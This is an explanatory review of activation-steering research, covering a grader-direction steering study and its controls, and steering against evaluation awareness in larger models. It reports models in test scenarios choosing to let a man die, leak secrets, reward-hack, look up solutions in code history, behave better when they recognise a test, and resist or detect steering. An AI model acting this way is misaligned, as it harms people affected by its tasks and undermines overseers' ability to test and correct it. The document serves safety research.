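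They first tested simulated misconduct, in which the model acts as an agent and can cause a man's death or steal company secrets. Positive steering made both more frequent, and negative steering made both less frequent. A commenter who repeated part of the study found that raising the steering strength from −0.3 to +0.3 increased the murder rate from 0.14 to 0.84. In a blackmail scenario, however, positive steering slightly improved the model's behavior and negative steering had no effect.

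The vector also affected reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the task-setter didn't intend. One test gives the model a task and a grading rule that a poor answer can satisfy. With negative steering, the model was more willing to give a good answer that would score badly. In the replication, the gap between the score under the rule and the answer's general quality grew from 5 points at −0.3 to 32 at +0.3.

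On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 88.1 to 79.6 per cent over the same range. In some cases, the model's reasoning reached the correct answer, but its output was a common misconception instead, on the grounds that the question looked like trivia and that the expected answer to trivia is often a misconception.

Steering in either direction slightly worsened the model's performance on 33 competition mathematics problems, each attempted four times at every steering strength. With strong negative steering, the model more often wrote friendly prose about the problem and either put its answer in the wrong format or didn't commit to one. Its success rate on 100 coding tasks hardly changed, but the set-up accidentally let it look up the solutions in the code's history. It did so in 6 attempts with negative steering, 11 without steering and 15 with positive steering. These differences are small enough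 that chance might explain them.

The human-grader direction did not improve everything. Negative steering increased sycophancy on three benchmarks and cheating on a set of impossible coding tasks, and steering had no clear effect on refusals of harmful requests. The researchers reported every evaluation they tried, including these results that did not fit the main claim.

### Two differences in every pair

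The commenter noticed that the pairs differ in two ways. A script that checks an answer rewards correctness, while a person who rates it rewards overall quality. The vector might therefore represent who grades, what the grader rewards, or both. To separate them, the commenter took 48 tasks and wrote all four combinations:

| | Marks the answer correct or incorrect | Rates overall quality |
|---|---|---|
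| Automated evaluator | MC | MQ |
| Human evaluator | HC | HQ |

If each label stands for the mean activation in that condition, two averages separate the factors:

evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The evaluator direction compares a machine with a human while holding the criterion fixed, and the criterion direction compares the criteria while holding the evaluator fixed. Adding the two directions cancels HC and MQ and leaves MC − HQ, the contrast in the original pairs.

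The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the criterion direction and 0.66 with the evaluator direction, so it contains a good deal of both. The commenter adds that the plane spanned by the two directions holds 87 per cent of the original vector's length. That figure is little evidence for this particular split, because the plane contains the recreated vector, MC − HQ, by construction, and that vector already had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Splitting MC − HQ into any other two parts would have given a figure about as high.

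The commenter also compared the original vector with a direction for ruthless versus ethical behaviour and found a cosine of 0.02. Such a low cosine doesn't rule out a push towards ruthlessness, because cosine is a poor guide to side effects. Steering with each part separately is a better test. The commenter first removed the overlap between the two directions, and included a random vector as a control. The table shows the change as steering strength goes from −0.3 to +0.3.

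| Measure | Original vector | Evaluator part | Criterion part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder rate | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.92 | 0.54 → 0.36 |
| Leaking rate | 0.34 → 0.92 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.38 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.48 |
| Reward-hacking gap | 5 → 32 | 8 → 30 | 11 → 16 | 17 → 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 0.881 → 0.796 | 0.876 → 0.832 | 0.863 → 0.825 | 0.853 → 0.857 |

The commenter concludes that misconduct depends on the criterion part of the vector, while reward hacking, truthfulness and personality depend on the evaluator part. The evidence is clear for reward hacking, because the evaluator part had almost the same effect as the whole vector. It is mixed for truthfulness, because the two parts lowered accuracy by similar amounts over this range of strengths, but only the evaluator part had much effect between −0.1 and +0.1.

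A mixed vector can also hide the effects of its parts when they offset each other. The original study reports that positive steering makes the model more Machiavellian, meaning manipulative and calculating. In the replication, the original vector at strength +0.3 left that personality score at 34 out of 100, the same as without steering. The evaluator part raised it to 44 and the criterion part lowered it to 27.

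*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case similar to *Steering towards “automated grading”*. It examines vectors meant to improve reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another. Nearly all the models' correct answers carried the label "contradiction" and nearly all their wrong ones "entailment", so a vector made from successes and failures mostly captured a preference for one label. One such vector, extracted with principal component analysis, cut accuracy on true entailments to 44.2 per cent. Remedies include balancing the labels in the two groups, removing the part of the vector that directly favours particular output words, and swapping the labels in the training text.

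Crossing two factors works only for differences that someone has thought of. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that differences in topic, style or length can remain even in data that researchers have tried to balance. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on many differences between positive and negative activations, then steers with each direction the autoencoder finds to see what it does. This could reveal an unexpected component, although the researcher still has to name it.

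### What the random vector did

The random vector, which has no meaning, changed the leaking rate by 46 points, and the original vector changed it by 58. A reader who saw only the original vector's result would therefore greatly overestimate how much the grader contributed to the change. The evidence that the grader mattered is stronger for murder, where the original vector changed the rate by 70 points and the random vector changed it by 18.

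All the misconduct rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per setting. At that sample size, chance could explain the random vector's effect on murder but not its effect on leaking.

A vector can change these rates in two ways without representing anything relevant. The commenter's table has no unsteered rate, but the random vector averaged about 0.7 in both scenarios at strengths of ±0.1, where it should have little effect. If that is close to the unsteered rate, the random vector lowered the murder rate at both +0.3 and −0.3. General disruption could explain this, because a disrupted model may fail to carry out a plan with several steps. In the leaking scenario, the random vector raised the rate with one sign and lowered it with the other, so its direction affected the result even though that direction was random.

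The same estimate shifts the emphasis of the main result towards the fall in the murder rate. The original vector would have lowered the rate by about 55 points on the human side and raised it by about 15 on the automated side, where it had less room to rise. Some of the fall could be due to lost ability, since strong negative steering also made the model vague about mathematics.

The random vector hardly affected TruthfulQA or reward hacking, even at ±0.3. One likely reason is that those tests average over many different questions, so a vector's arbitrary effects on single prompts mostly cancel out. The misconduct tests repeat one scenario many times, which makes the measured rate for that scenario more precise but doesn't average out the vector's arbitrary interaction with its wording. Researchers therefore need to measure random vectors on the same test as the real vector, and to write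 many versions of each scenario.

### Many random vectors

One random vector shows that a problem exists, but not how large the effects of random vectors usually are. With B random vectors, of which k have an effect at least as large as the real one, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With one random vector, p can't be lower than 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 vectors, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

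To show that a particular vector's gain is unusual, a study has to report the spread of the random vectors' effects as well as their average. A random vector and its reverse are equally likely, so their directional effects tend to cancel in the average, however large each one is. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared 109 settings in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with 20 random vectors of matched length for each. The real vectors raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124, while the random vectors had an average effect close to zero. This is good evidence that disruption alone did not produce the gains, but 20 random vectors give only a rough picture of the extremes of the spread.

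### Unrelated pairs and shuffled labels

Even 99 random vectors may be too easy to beat. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and the difference between two real texts tends to lie along the directions the model uses. A random vector spreads its length over thousands of directions, most of which hardly matter.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much this matters with an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. The vector raised the logit difference in favour of the target answer by 4.23. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

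| Control | Effect that 5% of the controls exceeded | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the activations' eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Same pairs, shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Restricting the random vectors to directions along which activations vary most brought them much closer to the real one. Vectors from unrelated contrastive pairs should be a demanding control for the same reason. Another commenter on the grader study suggested the pair "top shelf" and "bottom shelf". If that vector changed misconduct as much as the grader vector, the effect would not be evidence about graders. This is a realistic worry, because Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a UK AI Security Institute team found that unrelated vectors changed the results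 of a safety test as much as the intended ones did.

Shuffled labels are harder to interpret. The researcher keeps the real pairs but swaps the positive and negative texts in about half of them, chosen at random. This is meant to destroy the behaviour's direction, but it may leave it intact. Suppose three pairs have differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), which average to a vector of (3, 0). Swapping the third pair changes the average to (1, 0), and rescaling that to the original length gives (3, 0) again, so the control is identical to the vector it was meant to test.

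In Luo and colleagues' data, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that outperformed it had similarities above 0.8. A real vector that fails to outperform such controls may still be specific to its behaviour. Researchers who use shuffled labels should therefore report how similar the shuffled vectors are to the real one.

Shuffling the grader pairs would not have exposed the confound, because swapping the two members of a pair reverses the grader and the criterion together. Random vectors and unrelated pairs have the same limit. They can show that something in the pairs matters, but identifying which difference matters requires crossed pairs, which vary the grader and the criterion separately.

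### Controls that disrupt the model equally

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. If the real vector does more damage than its controls, the damage could explain its larger effect. Luo and colleagues therefore match each vector by its effect on unrelated text, which they measure as

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(p ‖ p_steered)

Here p and p_steered are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers adjust the strength of every vector until κ is between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour being tested. When the strength is small, κ grows with its square, so a vector that produces four times the κ of another at the same strength has to run at half the other's strength to match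 it.

At this matched level, ordinary random directions still produced 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect on average. Directional effects should cancel out over 320 random vectors, so this part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, so direction explains much of the rest.

Matching can also reveal a real effect. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), inserting one sentence that related to a mathematical concept but didn't name it raised the model's internal measure of the concept by 0.15 standard deviations. Unrelated sentences that disrupted the text equally had no effect.

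A small κ on neutral prompts doesn't guarantee that the model can still do long tasks. In tests of agent misconduct, a better control would also reduce ability on harmless tasks of similar length by as much as the grader vector does. If the grader vector at −0.3 and the control both cut success on those tasks by five points, but only the grader vector reduced misconduct, lost ability would be a poor explanation for the reduction.

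### The researchers' replies

The researchers wrote that they were confident in their main results but "not sure how to interpret them". They agreed in the comments that they should test unrelated and generic machine-versus-human vectors. In preliminary tests, a contrast between an AI reward model and a grading script, both machines, had also affected some of the behaviours. They took this as a sign that the difference between humans and machines doesn't explain everything.

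They also described a vector made from two versions of the same tasks, one with no grading statement and one with the human-grader statement. Steering towards the human side reduced misconduct, but steering away from it did not increase misconduct. They concluded that the increase in misconduct in the main experiment came mostly from the automated grader.

The geometry weakens this argument. The vectors for the human-grader and automated-grader statements have similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, presumably because both represent the presence of a grading statement. The main vector is the difference between them. If both have length 1, the difference has length √(2 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63, and the absolute value of its cosine with either one is only (1 − 0.8)/0.63 ≈ 0.32. Steering away from the human-grader statement therefore mostly removes the idea of being graded, rather than replacing a human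 grader with a machine. Steering with the automated-grader vector alone would test the claim more directly.

The researchers favor the explanation that the vector changes the model's persona. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn from text to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers' earlier post, *RL creates split personas*, proposes that reinforcement learning then teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns reward in a given context, but describes this idea as far from proven.

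A rival explanation is that the vector only gives the model information about what will earn a high score. This would explain the increase in reward hacking, but the researchers doubt that it explains murder, which no plausible grader would reward. A reader suggested a third explanation, that the model may take automated grading as a sign that it is in a game or test with no real stakes. The model's remarks about text adventures and trivia fit this explanation well. Stating in the automated-grader prompts that the outcome affects real people would help to test it.

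Another commenter doubted the persona explanation because larger models had not shown such broad misalignment. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes a report on a training run in which researchers found no misaligned persona. The commenter also asked what result could count against split personas, since a supporter can explain any surprising result by adding another split.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested one vector in one fairly small model, and that steering might produce behaviour that no realistic prompt would. Their first prompting experiments broadly agreed with the steering results. They guess that the model is following misaligned habits that training has attached to certain contexts, rather than reasoning about the grader.

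### Controls for a claim about meaning

Before researchers say that a behaviour changed because a vector represents "automated grading", the vector should pass these tests:

1. Crossed pairs. Every grader appears with every criterion, in several wordings, and the researchers steer with each component separately at matched disruption. The claim should name only the component that produces the effect.
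2. Random vectors. The effect exceeds those of at least 99 random vectors on the same test, with the whole spread reported.
3. Unrelated pairs. It also exceeds the effects of at least 19 vectors that the researchers made in the same way from contrasts such as top and bottom shelves.
4. Equal damage. The effect remains when the controls disturb neutral text as much and cost the model as much ability on harmless tasks.
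5. Rival meanings. Vectors for the most plausible alternatives, here machine versus human without grading, terse versus warm style, and game versus real stakes, don't produce the same pattern of results.
6. New scenarios and both signs. The effect appears across many versions of each scenario, and the results include the unsteered rate and several strengths in each direction.
7. Prompts. Telling the model in ordinary words that a script will grade it changes behaviour in the same direction.

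Testing 99 random vectors at two strengths with 50 runs each takes 9,900 runs per test. That is a lot for one vector, but researchers can reuse the results for every later vector at the same layer of the same model, provided they fix the level of disruption in advance. Without adding any runs, they could also use 50 versions of the scenario instead of repeating one version 50 times.

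## Steering in larger models: resistance and detection

Most of the evidence on activation steering comes from models with fewer than 30 billion weights, but developers want to use it on much larger ones. One important use is in safety tests, where a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers therefore steer the model towards treating the test as a real situation. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, warns that this may soon fail.

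The author argues that a model recovers from weak steering and loses ability under strong steering. If the range of useful strengths between the two narrows as models improve, eventually no strength will work. The author compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people mostly ignore, and strong steering to a delusion, which makes people less capable. The analogy is weak evidence about language models, but the author also ran an experiment.

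### The caracara test

The author had Claude test whether steering could make Google's Gemma 3 models call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. Claude made a steering vector by subtracting the activations at "hawk" in "The caracara is a(n) hawk" from those at "owl" in "The caracara is a(n) owl". It added this vector to models of several sizes at a range of strengths, asked each one what type of bird a caracara is, and counted the replies that contained the word "owl". It also gave the steered models five simple Python problems to measure how much ability they lost.

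The usable range runs from s_low, the weakest strength that produces the target behaviour often enough, to s_high, the strongest that leaves the model competent enough. A convenient measure of its width is

R = s_high / s_low

If s_low is 4 and s_high is 10, R is 2.5. If s_low is 9 and s_high is 7, R is about 0.8, and no strength works when R is below 1. Doubling the vector's length halves both s_low and s_high and leaves R unchanged, so R can be compared between models whose activations differ in size.

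In the post, the usable range shrank as the models got bigger. The largest models had none, because they became incoherent before they called the caracara an owl. The author tried two more questions on the three smaller models, with vectors from "Canberra" to "Sydney" and from "Mercury" to "Venus" or the reverse, and again found a narrower range in larger models.

### Objections to the test

Three questions are far too few to establish a trend, especially as the largest models were asked only one of them. Five Python problems are also too few to measure ability reliably, since each makes up a fifth of the score. Counting the word "owl" is a crude measure too, because a reply saying that a caracara is not an owl would count as a success.

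The vector was also weak. It came from one pair of sentences, so their peculiarities were not averaged out, and it pushed away from "hawk" although the right answer was "falcon". The activations came from the word itself, but activations from just before a model produces a behaviour tend to make better vectors. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, reports that vectors made from more training data tolerate stronger steering, so a one-pair vector should have an unusually narrow usable range in any model.

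The most serious objection is that the test steers towards a known falsehood. Suppose a vector adds k to the log-odds of the wrong answer per unit of strength, and these log-odds start at −b. The wrong answer reaches a probability of 50 per cent at a strength of b/k. A small model that gives "owl" a 27 per cent chance has b = 1, while a large model that gives it 0.25 per cent has b = 6. The large model then needs six times the strength, even though the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount per unit in both models. The range could therefore shrink because larger models are more accurate about birds.

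The author conceded in the comments that false facts are probably harder to steer towards than other targets, and suspected that larger models store facts more redundantly across more layers. The author still found the difference between model sizes worrying, but larger models' firmer knowledge could explain that difference too. The author also argued that firmer knowledge would matter less for evaluation awareness, where the model is usually guessing from hints.

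The post tested only the simplest kind of steering. One commenter suggested adding the vector at more layers. They had also tested a method based on the model's weight matrices on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and had seen no clear limit as size increased. The author replied that better methods would help, but that safety would then depend on researchers continuing to find them. *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* reports that steering Gemma 3 27B with SAE features for evaluation awareness changed its behaviour.

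### Model size in other studies

Two studies found that steering works less well in larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used contrastive activation addition to change how often three Llama 2 chat models refused harmful requests. They summarised the largest effect in each model with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

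where x is the number of weights in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all the decline comes between the two smallest. The curve has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so its good fit is no evidence for an exponential law. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra layers in a larger model "drown out" the vector. They left stronger vectors for future work, so a larger push might have restored the effect.

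The other study, *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026), used better methods. It steered OLMo-2 7B and 32B in every layer towards four faults, including sycophancy and toxicity, with four kinds of vector. It combined success, coherence and variety of wording into one score. The smaller model did significantly better in eight of the 16 combinations of fault and vector, and the larger one in two. The study tested both models at the same ten steering strengths, which may suit one better than the other, so it did not compare each model at its best.

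Other results suggest that larger models are easier to steer. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a nonlinear classifier on each layer's activations, find the direction that most affects its output, and add that direction in every layer. In an account of the later published version, UC San Diego quotes the researchers as writing that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Newer models also differ in their training, so size may not be the reason. Deshpande and colleagues included the same kind of vector in their tests but found the smaller OLMo model easier to steer overall.

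Other tests on Gemma 3 also make the caracara result look less general. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used differences in means to make a model call one software tool instead of another. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model wrote the full name of the intended tool.

| Gemma 3 model | 15 invented tools | Real airline tools | Real retail tools |
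|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31 | 60 | 7 |
| 4B | 56 | 57 | 10 |
| 12B | 73 | 70 | 47 |
| 27B | 78 | 47 | 43 |

The steady rise on invented tools is less impressive than it looks, because the vector acted at the last layer, where it worked much like raising the score of the tool name's first word. Steering in the middle layers did more than that, but Wu, Wang and colleagues compared the two only in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. On the real tools, with 30 attempts per model, there was no steady trend.

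The RePS vectors of Wu, Yu and colleagues offer a better comparison, because AxBench's score also takes competence into account. They scored slightly higher in Gemma 3 27B than in the 12B model, whereas a vector with no usable range left would score close to zero. But the trend depends on the method, since the score for low-rank changes to the prompt's activations, trained with the same objective, fell from 0.651 out of 2 in the 12B model to 0.436 in the 27B model.

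In the much smaller Pythia models, Billa found that the average effect of steering on one-token answers rose about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of work up to August 2024, found four papers that compared sizes within a model family, and none reported a clear relation with size. Da Silva and colleagues showed that steering also varies a great deal between families, so a trend in one may not hold in another.

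Together, these studies give little reason to expect that larger models always resist steering. They also can't rule out that the range of usable steering strengths narrows as models grow, because most report effects only at selected strengths and don't report where the range begins and ends.

### Recovery without training

The post's other evidence is that a large model sometimes recovers from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them with SAE features for unrelated subjects. They set each feature's strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

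In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The steering was still on, and the new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics, but a judge model scored it 75, up from 0 for the first attempt.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered replies and improved it in 3.8 per cent. Restarts improved the answer in less than 1 per cent of steered replies from Llama 3.1 8B and from Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. There were no restarts in 7,892 replies without steering, so steering evidently caused them. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of successful restarts in the 70B model, 3.6 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on SAE features.

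Size is only one possible explanation for the difference between models. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B at a layer 41 per cent of the way through the network, but steered three of the smaller models at about 60 per cent. They chose the earlier layer partly because recovery was clearer there, and it left the 70B model more layers in which to correct for the steering. Gemma 2 27B hardly ever recovered even when steered at 48 per cent, so depth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Training or architecture might also contribute.

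#### What triggers a restart

Off-topic text in its own reply is enough to make a model restart its answer, so a restart is not by itself evidence that the model detects interference with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings of steered replies. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases and about half of those restarts succeeded, so steering makes correction harder.

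What happens after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the steered model's text was in three conditions:

| Condition, with steering on | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
| Continuing an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage of the same length accounts for about half the improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism that opposes the steering, or from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than an ordinary passage.

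There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting all 26 to zero cut the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing similar random features left it at about 4 per cent. Most of the recovery therefore remained without the 26 features. They are also not simply detectors of off-topic text, since roughly half were more active when the text was on topic, and removing either half reduced recovery.

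Resistance with a success rate of 3.8 per cent wouldn't by itself stop a developer from using steering, but that figure may be too low, because the judge counted only explicit restarts and missed any silent return to the subject. Restarts also became much more common, at 31.7 per cent of replies, when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With that prompt, 14.8 per cent of all replies improved. A system prompt with similar wording could weaken steering that the developer wants.

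These results may be weak evidence about steering against evaluation awareness. McKenzie and colleagues left out the more abstract features because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. A sudden discussion of body positions is obviously wrong, but a model steered to treat a test as real may give a reply with nothing to correct.

### Training a model to detect steering

Models can also be trained to report steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models to say whether a vector had been injected and to name its concept. The training examples included vectors for 500 concepts, random vectors, and inputs with no vector. The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

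In a separate test, the researchers steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The last two columns give the percentage of attempts that produced the intended wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Detection, untrained | Detection, trained | Concept named, trained | Wrong answers, untrained | Wrong answers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
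| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

Without training, these models almost never reported the vector, and the 70B model did no better than the small ones. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey which found that Anthropic's Claude models could sometimes detect steering, but not reliably. They also cite a later study of open models that found traces of detection in the activations, but the last layers suppressed these traces. A model that hasn't been trained to detect steering may therefore hold information about it that it doesn't report.

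The trained models gave no false alarms in the main test, but they had learned to recognise one family of vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected 91 per cent of vectors from a logistic classifier, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the kind used in training, but 1 per cent of vectors from principal component analysis, which had a similarity of 0.29. Detection also depended on strength, rising in the same model from zero at a strength of 0.5 to 94 per cent at 2. The factual test used strengths of 4 to 32.

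The training made later layers of Gemma 2 9B turn different vectors towards one shared direction. The average cosine similarity between a vector's effect and that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vector was added, to about 0.75 at the last layer. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added the predicted final effect directly at the last layer, the model was as likely to report steering as after a normal injection.

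#### Detection did not bring resistance

Every model in the factual test gave more of the intended wrong answers after detection training, partly because the untrained models became incoherent first. At the highest steering strength, 55 per cent of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Detection training seems to have widened the range of usable steering strengths for false facts, which is the opposite of what the forum post predicts for models that are aware of steering.

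But the training also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest rise in wrong answers, fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on MMLU and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on school mathematics. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1 per cent. A control model given the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated task would show whether detection or the damage makes a model easier to steer.

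McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction. The trained model restarted more often under steering, but each restart was no more likely to succeed. Neither study rewarded a model for answering correctly while steered. Such training could plausibly produce real resistance, which should worry developers who rely on steering more than any other result.

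### A test of the usable range across sizes

Researchers should measure both ends of the range in at least two model families to find out whether it also narrows for good methods. Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion weights, would allow a direct comparison with the caracara test, and Qwen 3 would extend the comparison to 235 billion. On each model, they would test the post's one-pair vector, a difference in means from several hundred pairs, a trained vector, and a learned intervention in every layer.

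The targets should include false facts, personality traits and evaluation awareness, with at least 100 prompts for each. For the false facts, researchers should choose separate questions for each model, so that every model starts with the same confidence in the right answer, say 90 to 95 per cent. Otherwise they would again measure how much each model knows.

*How Far Can You Steer?* provides a good method for setting the maximum steering strength. It expresses strength as a share of the typical activation length and accepts a setting only if the lower confidence limit on the change in accuracy stays within the allowed loss on all three of its ability tests. It then fixes the setting before the final test. With about 1,500 questions per test, an allowed loss of 1 point would be too strict, because if a harmless vector changed 5 per cent of the answers, for better as often as for worse, the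 margin of error alone would be about 1.1 points. An allowed loss of 3 points is more practical, and the tests should include long reasoning and open-ended text, where incoherence may appear first.

Researchers should report s_low and s_high as well as R. If s_low rises with model size, larger models need stronger steering, and if s_high falls, steering damages them more easily. To detect silent recovery, people should rate the target behaviour in the first and last quarters of long replies. Researchers should also ask the untrained models whether they have been steered, using random vectors and unsteered runs as controls.

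If R shrank only for the one-pair vector, the caracara result would be due to a poor method. If R shrank for every method on false facts but not on evaluation awareness, the knowledge in larger models would just be harder to override, and safety testers could keep using steering. If R also shrank for every method on evaluation awareness, the post's warning would be right, and the trend would roughly indicate the model size at which testers need an alternative to steering.
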